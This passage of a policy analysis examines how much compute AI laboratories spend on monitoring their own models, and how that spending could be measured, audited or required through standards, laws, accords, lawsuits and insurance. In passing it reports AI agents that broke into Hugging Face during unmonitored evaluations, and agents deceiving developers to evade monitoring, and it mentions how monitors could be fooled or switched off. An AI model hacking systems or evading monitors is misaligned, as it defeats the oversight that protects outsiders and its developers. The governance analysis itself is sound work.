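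The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI accept part of Rodriguez's conclusion. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants legislation because one careless company could endanger everyone even if the rest behaved well. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the industry to agree on safety guidelines, since otherwise a cautious company will lose to those that ignore the risks. According to UA.News, they did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

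These statements may serve the companies' interests, because common rules would also bind their rivals. They are still evidence about voluntary spending, since the people who control the budgets are saying that competition makes it hard for one company to maintain restraint on its own.

### Signs that spending is holding up or falling

Outsiders cannot see the monitoring budget, but they can watch for changes in what laboratories publish and do.

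| What to watch | Spending is probably holding up | Spending may be falling |
|---|---|---|
| Cost estimate | OpenAI publishes a new overhead figure and says what work it covers | No new figure appears, or a lower one comes without an explanation |
| Coverage | New models and evaluations come under the rules before work on them begins | "All" becomes "most", or OpenAI raises the capability level at which the rules apply |
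| Frequency of checks | OpenAI meets its aim of checking frontier RL runs and Codex at least every 30 minutes | The aim disappears from later accounts |
| Human response | More kinds of traffic can page staff at any hour | OpenAI switches off alerts for more kinds of work |
| Action after an alert | Work stops until staff have explained a serious alert | Training continues through a serious breach |
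| Discovery of incidents | The laboratory's own monitors find them | The victims find them first |
| Staff | Engineers keep moving to safety work | Safety researchers leave and complain about a lack of compute |

Who discovers an incident is probably the hardest of these signs to fake, because a laboratory cannot stop an outside victim from disclosing an incident first, even though it can keep quiet about what it finds itself. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, while OpenAI's monitors caught the September breach.

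The cost estimate is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish detection rates with it. OpenAI has just shown its rivals how its pretraining is going, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding a new estimate.

A small change in the wording of a capability threshold can greatly change how much compute is used for monitoring. As OpenAI replaces older models, more of its work will pass the August threshold, set at the level of GPT‑5.6 Sol, and monitoring will use more compute. Raising the threshold to the level of Astra would reverse that increase, and OpenAI could present the change as a routine update.

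Anthropic faces an early test in January, when it must either begin the delayed pretraining or extend the delay. A start on schedule could reflect either good progress or commercial pressure, so the useful evidence will be whether Anthropic explains which security and alignment standards it had set and how it met them. Each new frontier model it trains will also test whether it keeps the 14-day wait, which Amodei has suggested may become longer (Mathur).

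## What a spending standard would measure, and how it could be checked

If laboratories had to meet a published standard, and an independent party checked that they did, outsiders would not have to infer safety spending from indirect signs. The standard could set a minimum for how much compute a laboratory spends on safety, how much model activity it monitors or how well the monitoring works, or it could require an assessor to approve the laboratory's safety case. A laboratory could meet any of these requirements on paper without becoming much safer.

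### A minimum safety share

In 2024, before the incidents of 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Budgets also include salaries, so a third of the budget may not mean a third of the compute. If it did, and research used 70 percent of a laboratory's compute, safety would get 23 percent of the total, nearly five times the estimate of about 5 percent for OpenAI's monitoring and evaluations. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a similar share for safety research, starting at about 5 percent of compute and rising to 25 percent.

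A spending standard rewards spending, which helps when competition tempts a laboratory to cut safety work. But a laboratory can comply by running the same check twice, choosing a needlessly large reviewer model or relabelling product work as safety. Without audited records, outsiders cannot settle even a simple dispute about the share of compute a laboratory uses for safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in 2024 Sam Altman reaffirmed OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute after Jan Leike said the company was not keeping it.

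A fixed share also penalises efficiency. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute for everything except monitoring, including 22.4 units for monitored inference, as in the middle estimate for OpenAI, and one unit for other safety work. It then cuts its monitoring overhead from 20 to 2 percent while catching the same incidents.

| | Overhead of 20% | Overhead of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4.48 units | 0.45 units |
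| Other safety work | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Total compute | 104.48 units | 100.45 units |
| Safety share | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Result under a 5% minimum | Passes | Fails |

To pass again, the laboratory would have to return about 3.8 of the 4 units it had saved to safety work. If it used them for good research, the public would gain, and this is the best argument for a broad minimum. But the laboratory would have little financial reason to look for monitors that use less compute, because it could keep almost none of the saving. A minimum for monitoring alone would be worse. If it were set at 4 percent of total compute, the laboratory would have to use about nine times as much compute for monitoring as it needed.

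### Minimum coverage

A coverage standard might require a laboratory to monitor 95 percent of its agentic inference, measured in compute. The laboratory in the example would pass before and after its improvement and could keep the whole saving. It would also pass if it had cut its costs by replacing a good reviewer with a probe that missed most misbehaviour, because the standard measures how much inference a laboratory monitors, not how well.

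Coverage addresses the most obvious failure of July 2026, OpenAI's unmonitored evaluations. But a 95 percent minimum might still have let the company exclude them if they made up less than 5 percent of its agentic inference. A standard would therefore also need a list of work that a laboratory may never exempt from monitoring, such as tests of hacking ability.

The rule would also have to define monitoring. Where OpenAI screens traffic with probes, coverage may be 100 percent if a probe counts as a monitor, but perhaps 15 percent if only the language-model reviewer counts.

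### Time to detection

A performance standard would test whether the monitors catch misbehaviour, whatever they cost. An outside tester could plant incidents in a laboratory's traffic, for example altered transcripts in which an agent tries to leave its sandbox, and record how long the monitors take to raise an alarm. The laboratory that cut its overhead to 2 percent would still pass and keep the saving, but one that saved money by weakening its monitors should fail.

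Average detection time is a poor measure because it ignores missed incidents. Suppose monitor A catches 60 of 100 planted incidents after an average of 10 minutes, and monitor B catches 95 after an average of 20. By average time, A looks twice as good, although it misses eight times as many incidents. A better measure would be the share of all planted incidents that a monitor catches within a set time, such as 30 minutes. The test should also continue until someone stops the job, since a laboratory could raise an alarm promptly and then ignore it.

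A laboratory could meet this standard without monitoring well if it trained its monitors on the incidents in the test. To prevent this, the tester would have to keep the incidents secret and replace them often. Even then, they would resemble only the kinds of misbehaviour the tester had thought of. A small test is also imprecise. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted incidents, its true detection rate on incidents of that kind could plausibly be anywhere between 83 and 94 percent.

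### An approved safety case

OpenAI currently approves its own safety cases. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the danger of a company's work over a coming period. The government would then set a limit on the weighted average of their estimates, such as a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe. For comparison, the project cites the American aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

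Under this approach, a laboratory gets credit for any measure that convinces the assessors, including measures that a compute share would not count. It could earn approval by choosing a design that is easier to monitor but less efficient, or by withdrawing a model that staff had caught misbehaving. Monitoring that used less compute would be welcome as long as the assessors agreed that it worked as well, although their agreement could take time.

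The danger is that a document could persuade assessors that an unsafe system is safe. Assessors have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of flights that aviation engineers can draw on, so an estimated risk of 1 percent per month would be mostly judgment. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors and warns that a government could use such subjective decisions to punish a company it disliked.

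LawAI (2025), a group that studies AI law, suggested four criteria for defining which models a law should cover: the definition should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. These criteria also suit the choice of a spending standard. A fixed share is clear but tracks risk poorly, while a safety case is flexible but leaves much to judgment. For monitoring, the best basis is probably minimum coverage combined with a secret detection test. The coverage rule would prevent gaps, and the test would stop a laboratory from meeting it with a useless monitor. Laboratories could still publish what they spend so that outsiders would notice a sudden cut, but a lower figure should not count as a failure by itself.

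### Logging and publishing compute use

To check coverage or spending, an auditor needs records of how a laboratory used its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system for this called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. They designed it mainly to verify limits on capability research, but much of it would also work for verifying monitoring.

The laboratory would first log every job in a database, with the GPU-hours it used (the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours they ran). It would classify each job as research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, or monitoring. Each entry would give the job's owner or user, the kind of chip and the time. Entries for research jobs would also record their code and datasets, while entries for the other types would record the model, the number of tokens and usually a transcript.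 The laboratory would omit transcripts for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

Some entries would also contain pointers to related jobs. A monitoring job would point to the work it monitored, which would allow an auditor to calculate both overhead and coverage. Here is an invented log for two weeks of agentic inference:

| Work | GPU-hours | GPU-hours spent monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
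| RL rollouts | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Coding agents | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Evaluations | 100,000 | 0 |

The laboratory monitored 900,000 of its 1,000,000 GPU-hours, so its coverage was 90 percent. Monitoring used 150,000 GPU-hours, an overhead of 16.7 percent of the monitored hours. The log also shows that the overhead was 20 percent for rollouts and 10 percent for coding agents, and that the laboratory did not monitor the evaluations.

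Next, the laboratory would convert its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because newer chips do more work per hour. The conversion can change the result considerably. Suppose a laboratory uses old chips for 10,000 hours of monitoring and new ones for 90,000 hours of other work. Monitoring takes 10 percent of the raw hours. If each new chip is equivalent to four old ones, monitoring takes only 2.7 percent of the compute (10,000 ÷ 370,000).

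AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and the laboratory would estimate how much of its compute was idle. It would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, the ratios it used to convert between types of chip, the likely error, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

The public report would also describe some projects that the laboratory had classified as something other than capability research. Dean and Larsen suggest choosing about 30 at random, with probability proportional to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute classified this way had actually gone to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including some of that research. If the share were 1 percent, the chance would be 26 percent in one report, but nearly 100 percent over a year of fortnightly reports.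 Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled work from the laboratory's description.

Dean and Larsen would eventually have companies report these figures in financial disclosures or another place where false statements carry legal penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to then check the numbers more carefully. The proposed report does not include overhead or coverage, so a monitoring standard would have to require them separately.

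### What an auditor would have to verify

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the company used the compute in its records as it claims, and that it is not using compute that the records leave out. The second task matters for monitoring too, because a laboratory could switch off its safeguards on hidden machines. If a laboratory monitored all 1,000 units of agentic inference in its log but ran another 200 unmonitored units on undeclared rented chips, it would be monitoring only 83 percent of its agentic inference.

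Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method could not withstand a determined attempt to cheat. The ways of cheating that worry them most include using outside compute and misclassifying capability research, either of which could happen without the company's leaders lying outright. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. This figure comes from their analysis of possible attacks, not from a trial audit.

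If the 6 percent refers to the laboratory's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. That is probably accurate enough to tell whether it had made a large cut. It is far too imprecise to check a minimum monitoring share, since the middle estimate of OpenAI's monitoring is only 4.3 percent of its total compute. To check monitoring, auditors would do better to test the links between particular rollouts and their monitors.

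More thorough checks also reveal more secrets, because an auditor who reads code, datasets and transcripts can learn how a laboratory builds its models. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Technical experts could not settle the number, because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. They likewise cannot settle how much error to accept in compute disclosures.

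Chips could reduce this problem by producing cryptographic proof of how a laboratory had used them, without revealing the details of its training. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify already or will be able to verify soon. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready for use. The survey is about treaties between countries that may try to deceive each other. A company that has agreed to an audit can give its auditor ordinary logs and access to its staff, so disclosures could start before the special hardware exists.

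### The 15 percent cap

Dean and Larsen illustrate their disclosure with one breakdown for a laboratory at full speed and another for the same laboratory after it moves compute out of capability research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that is also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
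| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 4 percent for safeguard classifiers covers detecting misuse, mostly by customers, while the middle estimate of 4.3 percent for OpenAI covers monitoring its own research. In both breakdowns, the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as customer inference, far more than the roughly 1 percent that Anthropic's newest filters add. At 1 percent, the classifiers would take only about 0.2 percent of the laboratory's compute at full speed.

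The proposed limit is slightly stricter than the second breakdown. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the proposal, would cap capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

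A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If a laboratory cuts the share of compute it uses for capabilities from 66 to 15 percent, it needs 4.4 times as much total compute to make the same progress. If effective compute triples each year, the eventual delay is ln(4.4) ÷ ln(3), or 1.3 years. If it grows fivefold each year, the delay is 0.9 years. This calculation leaves out the effect of AI on the speed of research, which is central to an intelligence explosion, so it shows only that a year is a reasonable order of magnitude.

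Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail, and that a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use the time to prepare stronger measures. The AI Futures Project, where both work, points out that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable than it would be later. IFP, a Washington think tank, would instead wait until automated AI research crossed a danger threshold before pushing companies to move resources elsewhere.

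A cap on capability research does not penalise a laboratory for monitoring with less compute. The laboratory that reduced its overhead from 20 to 2 percent could use the saved compute to serve customers and stay within the cap. But it could also stop monitoring and still comply, so the cap could not replace a monitoring standard.

### Drawing the line around capability research

Dean and Larsen define capability research to include any use of compute that makes models at all more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training stronger models, testing new algorithms, generating or filtering training data, and the internal inference that supports this work. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to find. They mainly want to prevent a laboratory from making large gains in capability with compute that it has classified as something else.

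In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count too much work as capability research than too little. The simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, and nobody could evade it, but a cap would then also restrict safety research and customer service. They therefore allow exceptions, including one for narrow safety work, but would drop some if experts could not agree on how to apply them. They would not spend much effort classifying work that uses little compute.

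Monitoring is hard to classify when a laboratory uses the findings to improve its models. Suppose a reviewer finds 50 broken tasks among thousands of rollouts, and engineers repair them before the next training run, which probably makes the next model more capable. Under a strict reading of Dean and Larsen's definition, the monitoring would then count as capability research, and a laboratory close to its cap might leave the tasks broken. But if everything labelled "monitoring" were exempt, a laboratory could use its monitors to grade and filter training data on a large scale and report this as safety work.

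An auditor would have difficulty detecting such reuse from the proposed log, because monitoring entries, unlike those for customer and internal inference, would not record whether the output feeds into training. Adding that field would be sensible. The auditor could then count the original check as monitoring if the laboratory would have run it anyway, and count repairs, filtering and further training on the results as capability research.

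Honesty training, which makes a model both safer and more useful, raises a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory uses 13 percent of its compute for ordinary capability research and 4 percent for honesty training. If both count toward a 15 percent cap, the laboratory must cut 2 percentage points, and it might well cut them from honesty training. If honesty training were exempt, the laboratory would have a reason to label as much of its other work as possible as honesty training.

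The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding this judgment by requiring laboratories to publish the results, and nearly all the code, of any work that counts towards a minimum safety share. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. However, researchers might avoid using the company's newest methods in safety experiments if they would have to reveal them. The rule also suits research better than monitoring, because publishing a monitor's code and output could expose private data and help future models learn to evade it.

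### What outside assessors can see now

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the responsible staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
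|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including failures that tests and monitors missed | One run; the parties have not settled the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and breadth of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
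| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

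Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to accept embedded evaluators with the access of employees. Amodei had proposed continuing access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI's assessors have short assignments, cannot read its internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, as thezvi notes. None of them will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

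Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called this a retreat from the pledge and said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. The researchers are in dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

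thezvi still considers the four assessors credible and the work valuable, though Goodfire's part looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. The company describes the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access.

For a monitoring standard, METR's assignment is the most useful of the four. METR can sample rollouts from the largest run and compare them with OpenAI's monitoring records, so it may be able to estimate what share of misbehaviour the monitors missed in that run. METR and Redwood Research's summer review also estimated coverage, which suggests outsiders can measure it when a laboratory cooperates. But none of the four assignments includes an audit of how much compute OpenAI uses for monitoring, or a search for compute missing from its records.

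## How a voluntary practice could become a requirement

OpenAI can decline to renew its agreements with outside assessors and can rewrite its own monitoring rules. Laws, industry standards, lawsuits and insurance policies could each make these practices harder to drop. By December 2026 several laws covered some of laboratories' safety practices, but the main laws, in the European Union, California and New York, set no minimum for monitoring during training.

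### What existing laws require

| Law | Companies covered | Enforcement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | European Commission, which gained the power to fine in August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
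| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The European rules come closest to requiring compute for safety. Companies can show that they meet the rules by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company's management must ensure that the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including compute. Teams that evaluate models must also have enough compute for long test runs and repeats. But the code doesn't specify how much compute is appropriate, so a laboratory that used 1 percent of its compute for safety and one that used 10 percent could both claim to comply.

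The code also calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points in development. It does not require companies to monitor any particular share of rollouts. The AI Act may not apply at all to a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one that was the main driver of the July incident.

California's law covers internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The $1 million fine is too small to influence a monitoring budget, since OpenAI would spend that much on monitoring in about four hours at the middle estimate of $2.1 billion a year. The maximum European fine is more serious. Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, it would be about $390 million, enough to pay for more than two months of monitoring.

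SB 53 can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, because it requires companies to follow their own published frameworks. If OpenAI wrote its August monitoring rules into its framework, California could penalise it for ignoring them. OpenAI could later weaken the framework, but it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

OpenAI (2026) published its framework for meeting legal duties, including California's, on 28 May, before it announced those rules. California has little to enforce unless OpenAI adds the rules to that framework.

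The law might not have required OpenAI to report the July incident. Developers must tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The July incident hurt nobody, and it is debatable whether the agents' conduct met the second definition.

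New York's law is similar to California's but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law go further and require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, which could reveal whether a laboratory does what it has promised. But if the auditors check a laboratory only against its own framework, they will miss a gap like the one in July unless the framework promised to monitor evaluations.

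### Proposals for a federal law

OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 proposed that Congress turn recent and pending state laws, including these three, into national ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes this as "reverse federalism". A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared the same week. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the bill ran to 269 pages, and people were soon arguing about how much state law it would override.

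In September OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" with common testing and independent assessment. It added that a company should slow down if it could not otherwise meet a safety standard.

On 30 November, Amodei went further, outlining a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the law, the government could halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

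That wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The AI Futures Project suggests an even longer wait, of perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before companies could use it for AI research. None of these waiting periods would require monitoring, but they would give staff time to examine a model before it began to influence its successor.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that limits on how far AI may surpass people should change as safety methods improve, and that a laboratory should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold. They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and make monitorability the main test at the first threshold.

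A monitorability test would affect compute budgets, because a laboratory might have to accept the monitorability tax and use a smaller model that reasons for longer. But a laboratory could pass the test and then switch its monitors off, so the rule would also have to require monitoring. The essay mentions no law or enforcer, but it says that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company could not tell whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

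The AI Futures Project suggests that 70 percent of compute should go to serving outside users, in addition to the 25 percent minimum for published safety work. This leaves 5 percent for everything else. Monitoring might have to fit into that 5 percent, because laboratories could not safely publish all their monitors' code and output. There would be much less training to monitor, but the rule would still need an exemption for monitoring, so that it did not compete for compute with the remaining capability research.

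David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He objected that fixed costs would burden small companies and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A capability threshold could exempt most of those models. Safety advocates reply that some small models are dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

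The policy analyst Dean Ball approved of OpenAI's June proposal that CAISI, a civilian federal body, should test models in a mostly unclassified process. He warned that classified testing could become a permit system in practice. That objection would apply more strongly to a rule requiring officials to approve a safety case before each training run, since such approval is a licence.

As of 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could find no new law and no real enforcement. The Business Times reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterms have made safety legislation more likely, but the three bills Amodei endorsed by name concern exports of chips and other technology. President Trump could also veto a safety law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that his administration has so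 far preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach in September.

### The White House Accord

That preference led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The accord addresses training more directly than the state laws do. The signatories agreed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also agreed to make sure that models do not hack other systems.

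Each company also promised an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common auditor or specify a single testing method. A signatory could therefore hire an auditor of its choice to check a light form of monitoring and still keep its promise.

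Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. Congress did not pass it, no agency has the job of enforcing it, and it contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

A broken promise could still have consequences under other laws. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors. A company that falsely claimed to monitor its training could face a case under either, although it could avoid one by announcing that it had stopped.

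The accord says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. The next official document may be a report on AI's risks and opportunities from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior federal officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The group has 120 days to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report is due at the start of February 2027.

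### Safety cases as an industry rule

Laboratories could also agree on standards among themselves. In September OpenAI proposed that each frontier RL run should have a safety case before it starts, and that companies should develop common standards through industry bodies. A laboratory would then have to plan and pay for its monitoring before the model began to act.

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain adopted a rule of this kind for offshore oil. The operator of a platform must write a safety case, which explains what could go wrong and why its precautions are sufficient, and a public regulator must accept it before the platform can operate. The regulator does not have to specify each piece of equipment. A safety case for an RL run could likewise let the laboratory choose its monitors, as long as it showed what the monitors covered, what they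 had missed in tests and who would stop the run after an alarm.

OpenAI's internal rule has the same basic form, but the company approves its own cases. A common standard would need someone outside the laboratory who could reject a case. It would also have to cover more than RL runs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated, so a rule limited to RL would not have covered them. It might still have helped staff recognise the warning signs in May's training run.

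A safety case can become a formality that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A laboratory could easily make the same assumption about a new training run after several runs without trouble.

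### The antitrust problem

An agreement between rival companies can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

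Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, which can mean limiting the quality of products or the pace of production as well as the quantity. Under that reading, of the proposals, OpenAI's limit on how capable AI may become would be the most open to legal challenge if companies adopted it by private agreement, because rivals would be agreeing not to improve their products.

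Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against a group of lawyers who had jointly refused to take new cases defending poor clients until their fees rose, even though better pay might have improved the representation those clients received.

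An agreement to monitor training should be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow it down. Holland & Knight distinguish a promise to "collectively slow capability development" from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. An agreement to monitor all tool use during training is closer to the joint research promise, because each company could still train as fast as it liked. The antitrust risk would grow if the agreement also required every member to pause after one member's alarm, or if companies exchanged detailed compute budgets that revealed their plans. Embedded evaluators avoid most of this risk because each laboratory can hire its own.

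Existing exemptions help only partly. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. If the participants notify the government, a successful plaintiff recovers only the actual loss instead of the usual triple. But the protection for standard-setting covers the body that writes the standard, not the companies taking part, and the act was not written for agreements to slow research.

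Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, and a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff addresses the antitrust problem. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December. The American Conservative compares such a waiver to the National Recovery Administration, under which the government let industries coordinate in the 1930s. It also draws a comparison with railway companies that used published rates to stop one another from undercutting agreed prices.

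The comparison is a good reason to keep any antitrust waiver narrow. If a waiver covered only monitoring methods and incident reports, companies would have little opportunity to raise prices or cut research together, but they would have much more if it covered the pace of development. A law requiring monitoring would avoid the problem because companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. Antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby together for such a law.

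### Courts and the duty of care

Courts could require monitoring without any new law, but only after someone was harmed and sued. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Judges and juries often decide what counts as reasonable care by looking at what other companies in the industry do. If most laboratories monitored their training, one that didn't would have difficulty explaining why.

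An American court rejected the reverse argument, that a precaution cannot be necessary if hardly anyone takes it, in a shipping case. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* each lost a coal barge in a storm off the east coast. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving radio warnings, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied receivers at the time.

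In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway. A receiver cost little compared with a barge. Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices, so courts must decide what care requires.

The parallel with July is close because OpenAI already had monitors and did not run them on the evaluations. A plaintiff could cite OpenAI's replay of the incident as evidence that a suitable precaution was available, although OpenAI could answer that it had improved the monitor since. The monitoring would probably have been affordable too. If it added 20 percent to the cost, a $1.8 million evaluation, the invented figure used earlier for a test of ExploitGym's size, would cost about $360,000 more.

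Hand later expressed the comparison as a formula. In a 1947 case about another barge, he wrote that an owner is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss. In the earlier hypothetical example, monitoring costs $2.1 billion a year and a serious incident costs outsiders $15 billion. Treating P as the number of incidents that monitoring would prevent in a year, the laboratory would be negligent not to monitor if this were more than 0.14, or about one every seven years. Self-interest alone would justify monitoring only at one every 2.4 years, so liability could make it worthwhile in many more cases.

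Lawsuits are an unreliable way to make monitoring a requirement. A victim must prove that monitoring would have prevented the harm, but the laboratory holds the logs needed to prove it. Many American courts also refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so a company that lost business after an attack might recover nothing. Liability can even discourage laboratories from adopting strict internal rules, because a plaintiff can use a laboratory's breach of its own policy as evidence against it.

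SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have made the standard of care more predictable. Private bodies approved by the state would certify developers, and a certified developer would have some protection against lawsuits over harm its models caused. Laboratories would therefore have a strong reason to meet the certifier's standard, which could include monitoring. But certifiers would also compete for customers, who might prefer the least demanding one. The bill did not pass in its first year.

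### What insurers could demand

An insurer can demand precautions before anyone is harmed by making them a condition of cover. Many cyber insurers did this around 2021, when ransomware losses led them to require customers to log in with more than a password. An AI insurer could refuse to cover a laboratory that ran frontier models with access to tools and did not monitor them.

That would require insurers to know how much monitoring reduces losses. They have few claims to learn from, and OpenAI has not published the detection rates that would help them set a price. Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An insurer that doesn't cover a laboratory for such claims has no reason to check its monitoring.

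### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

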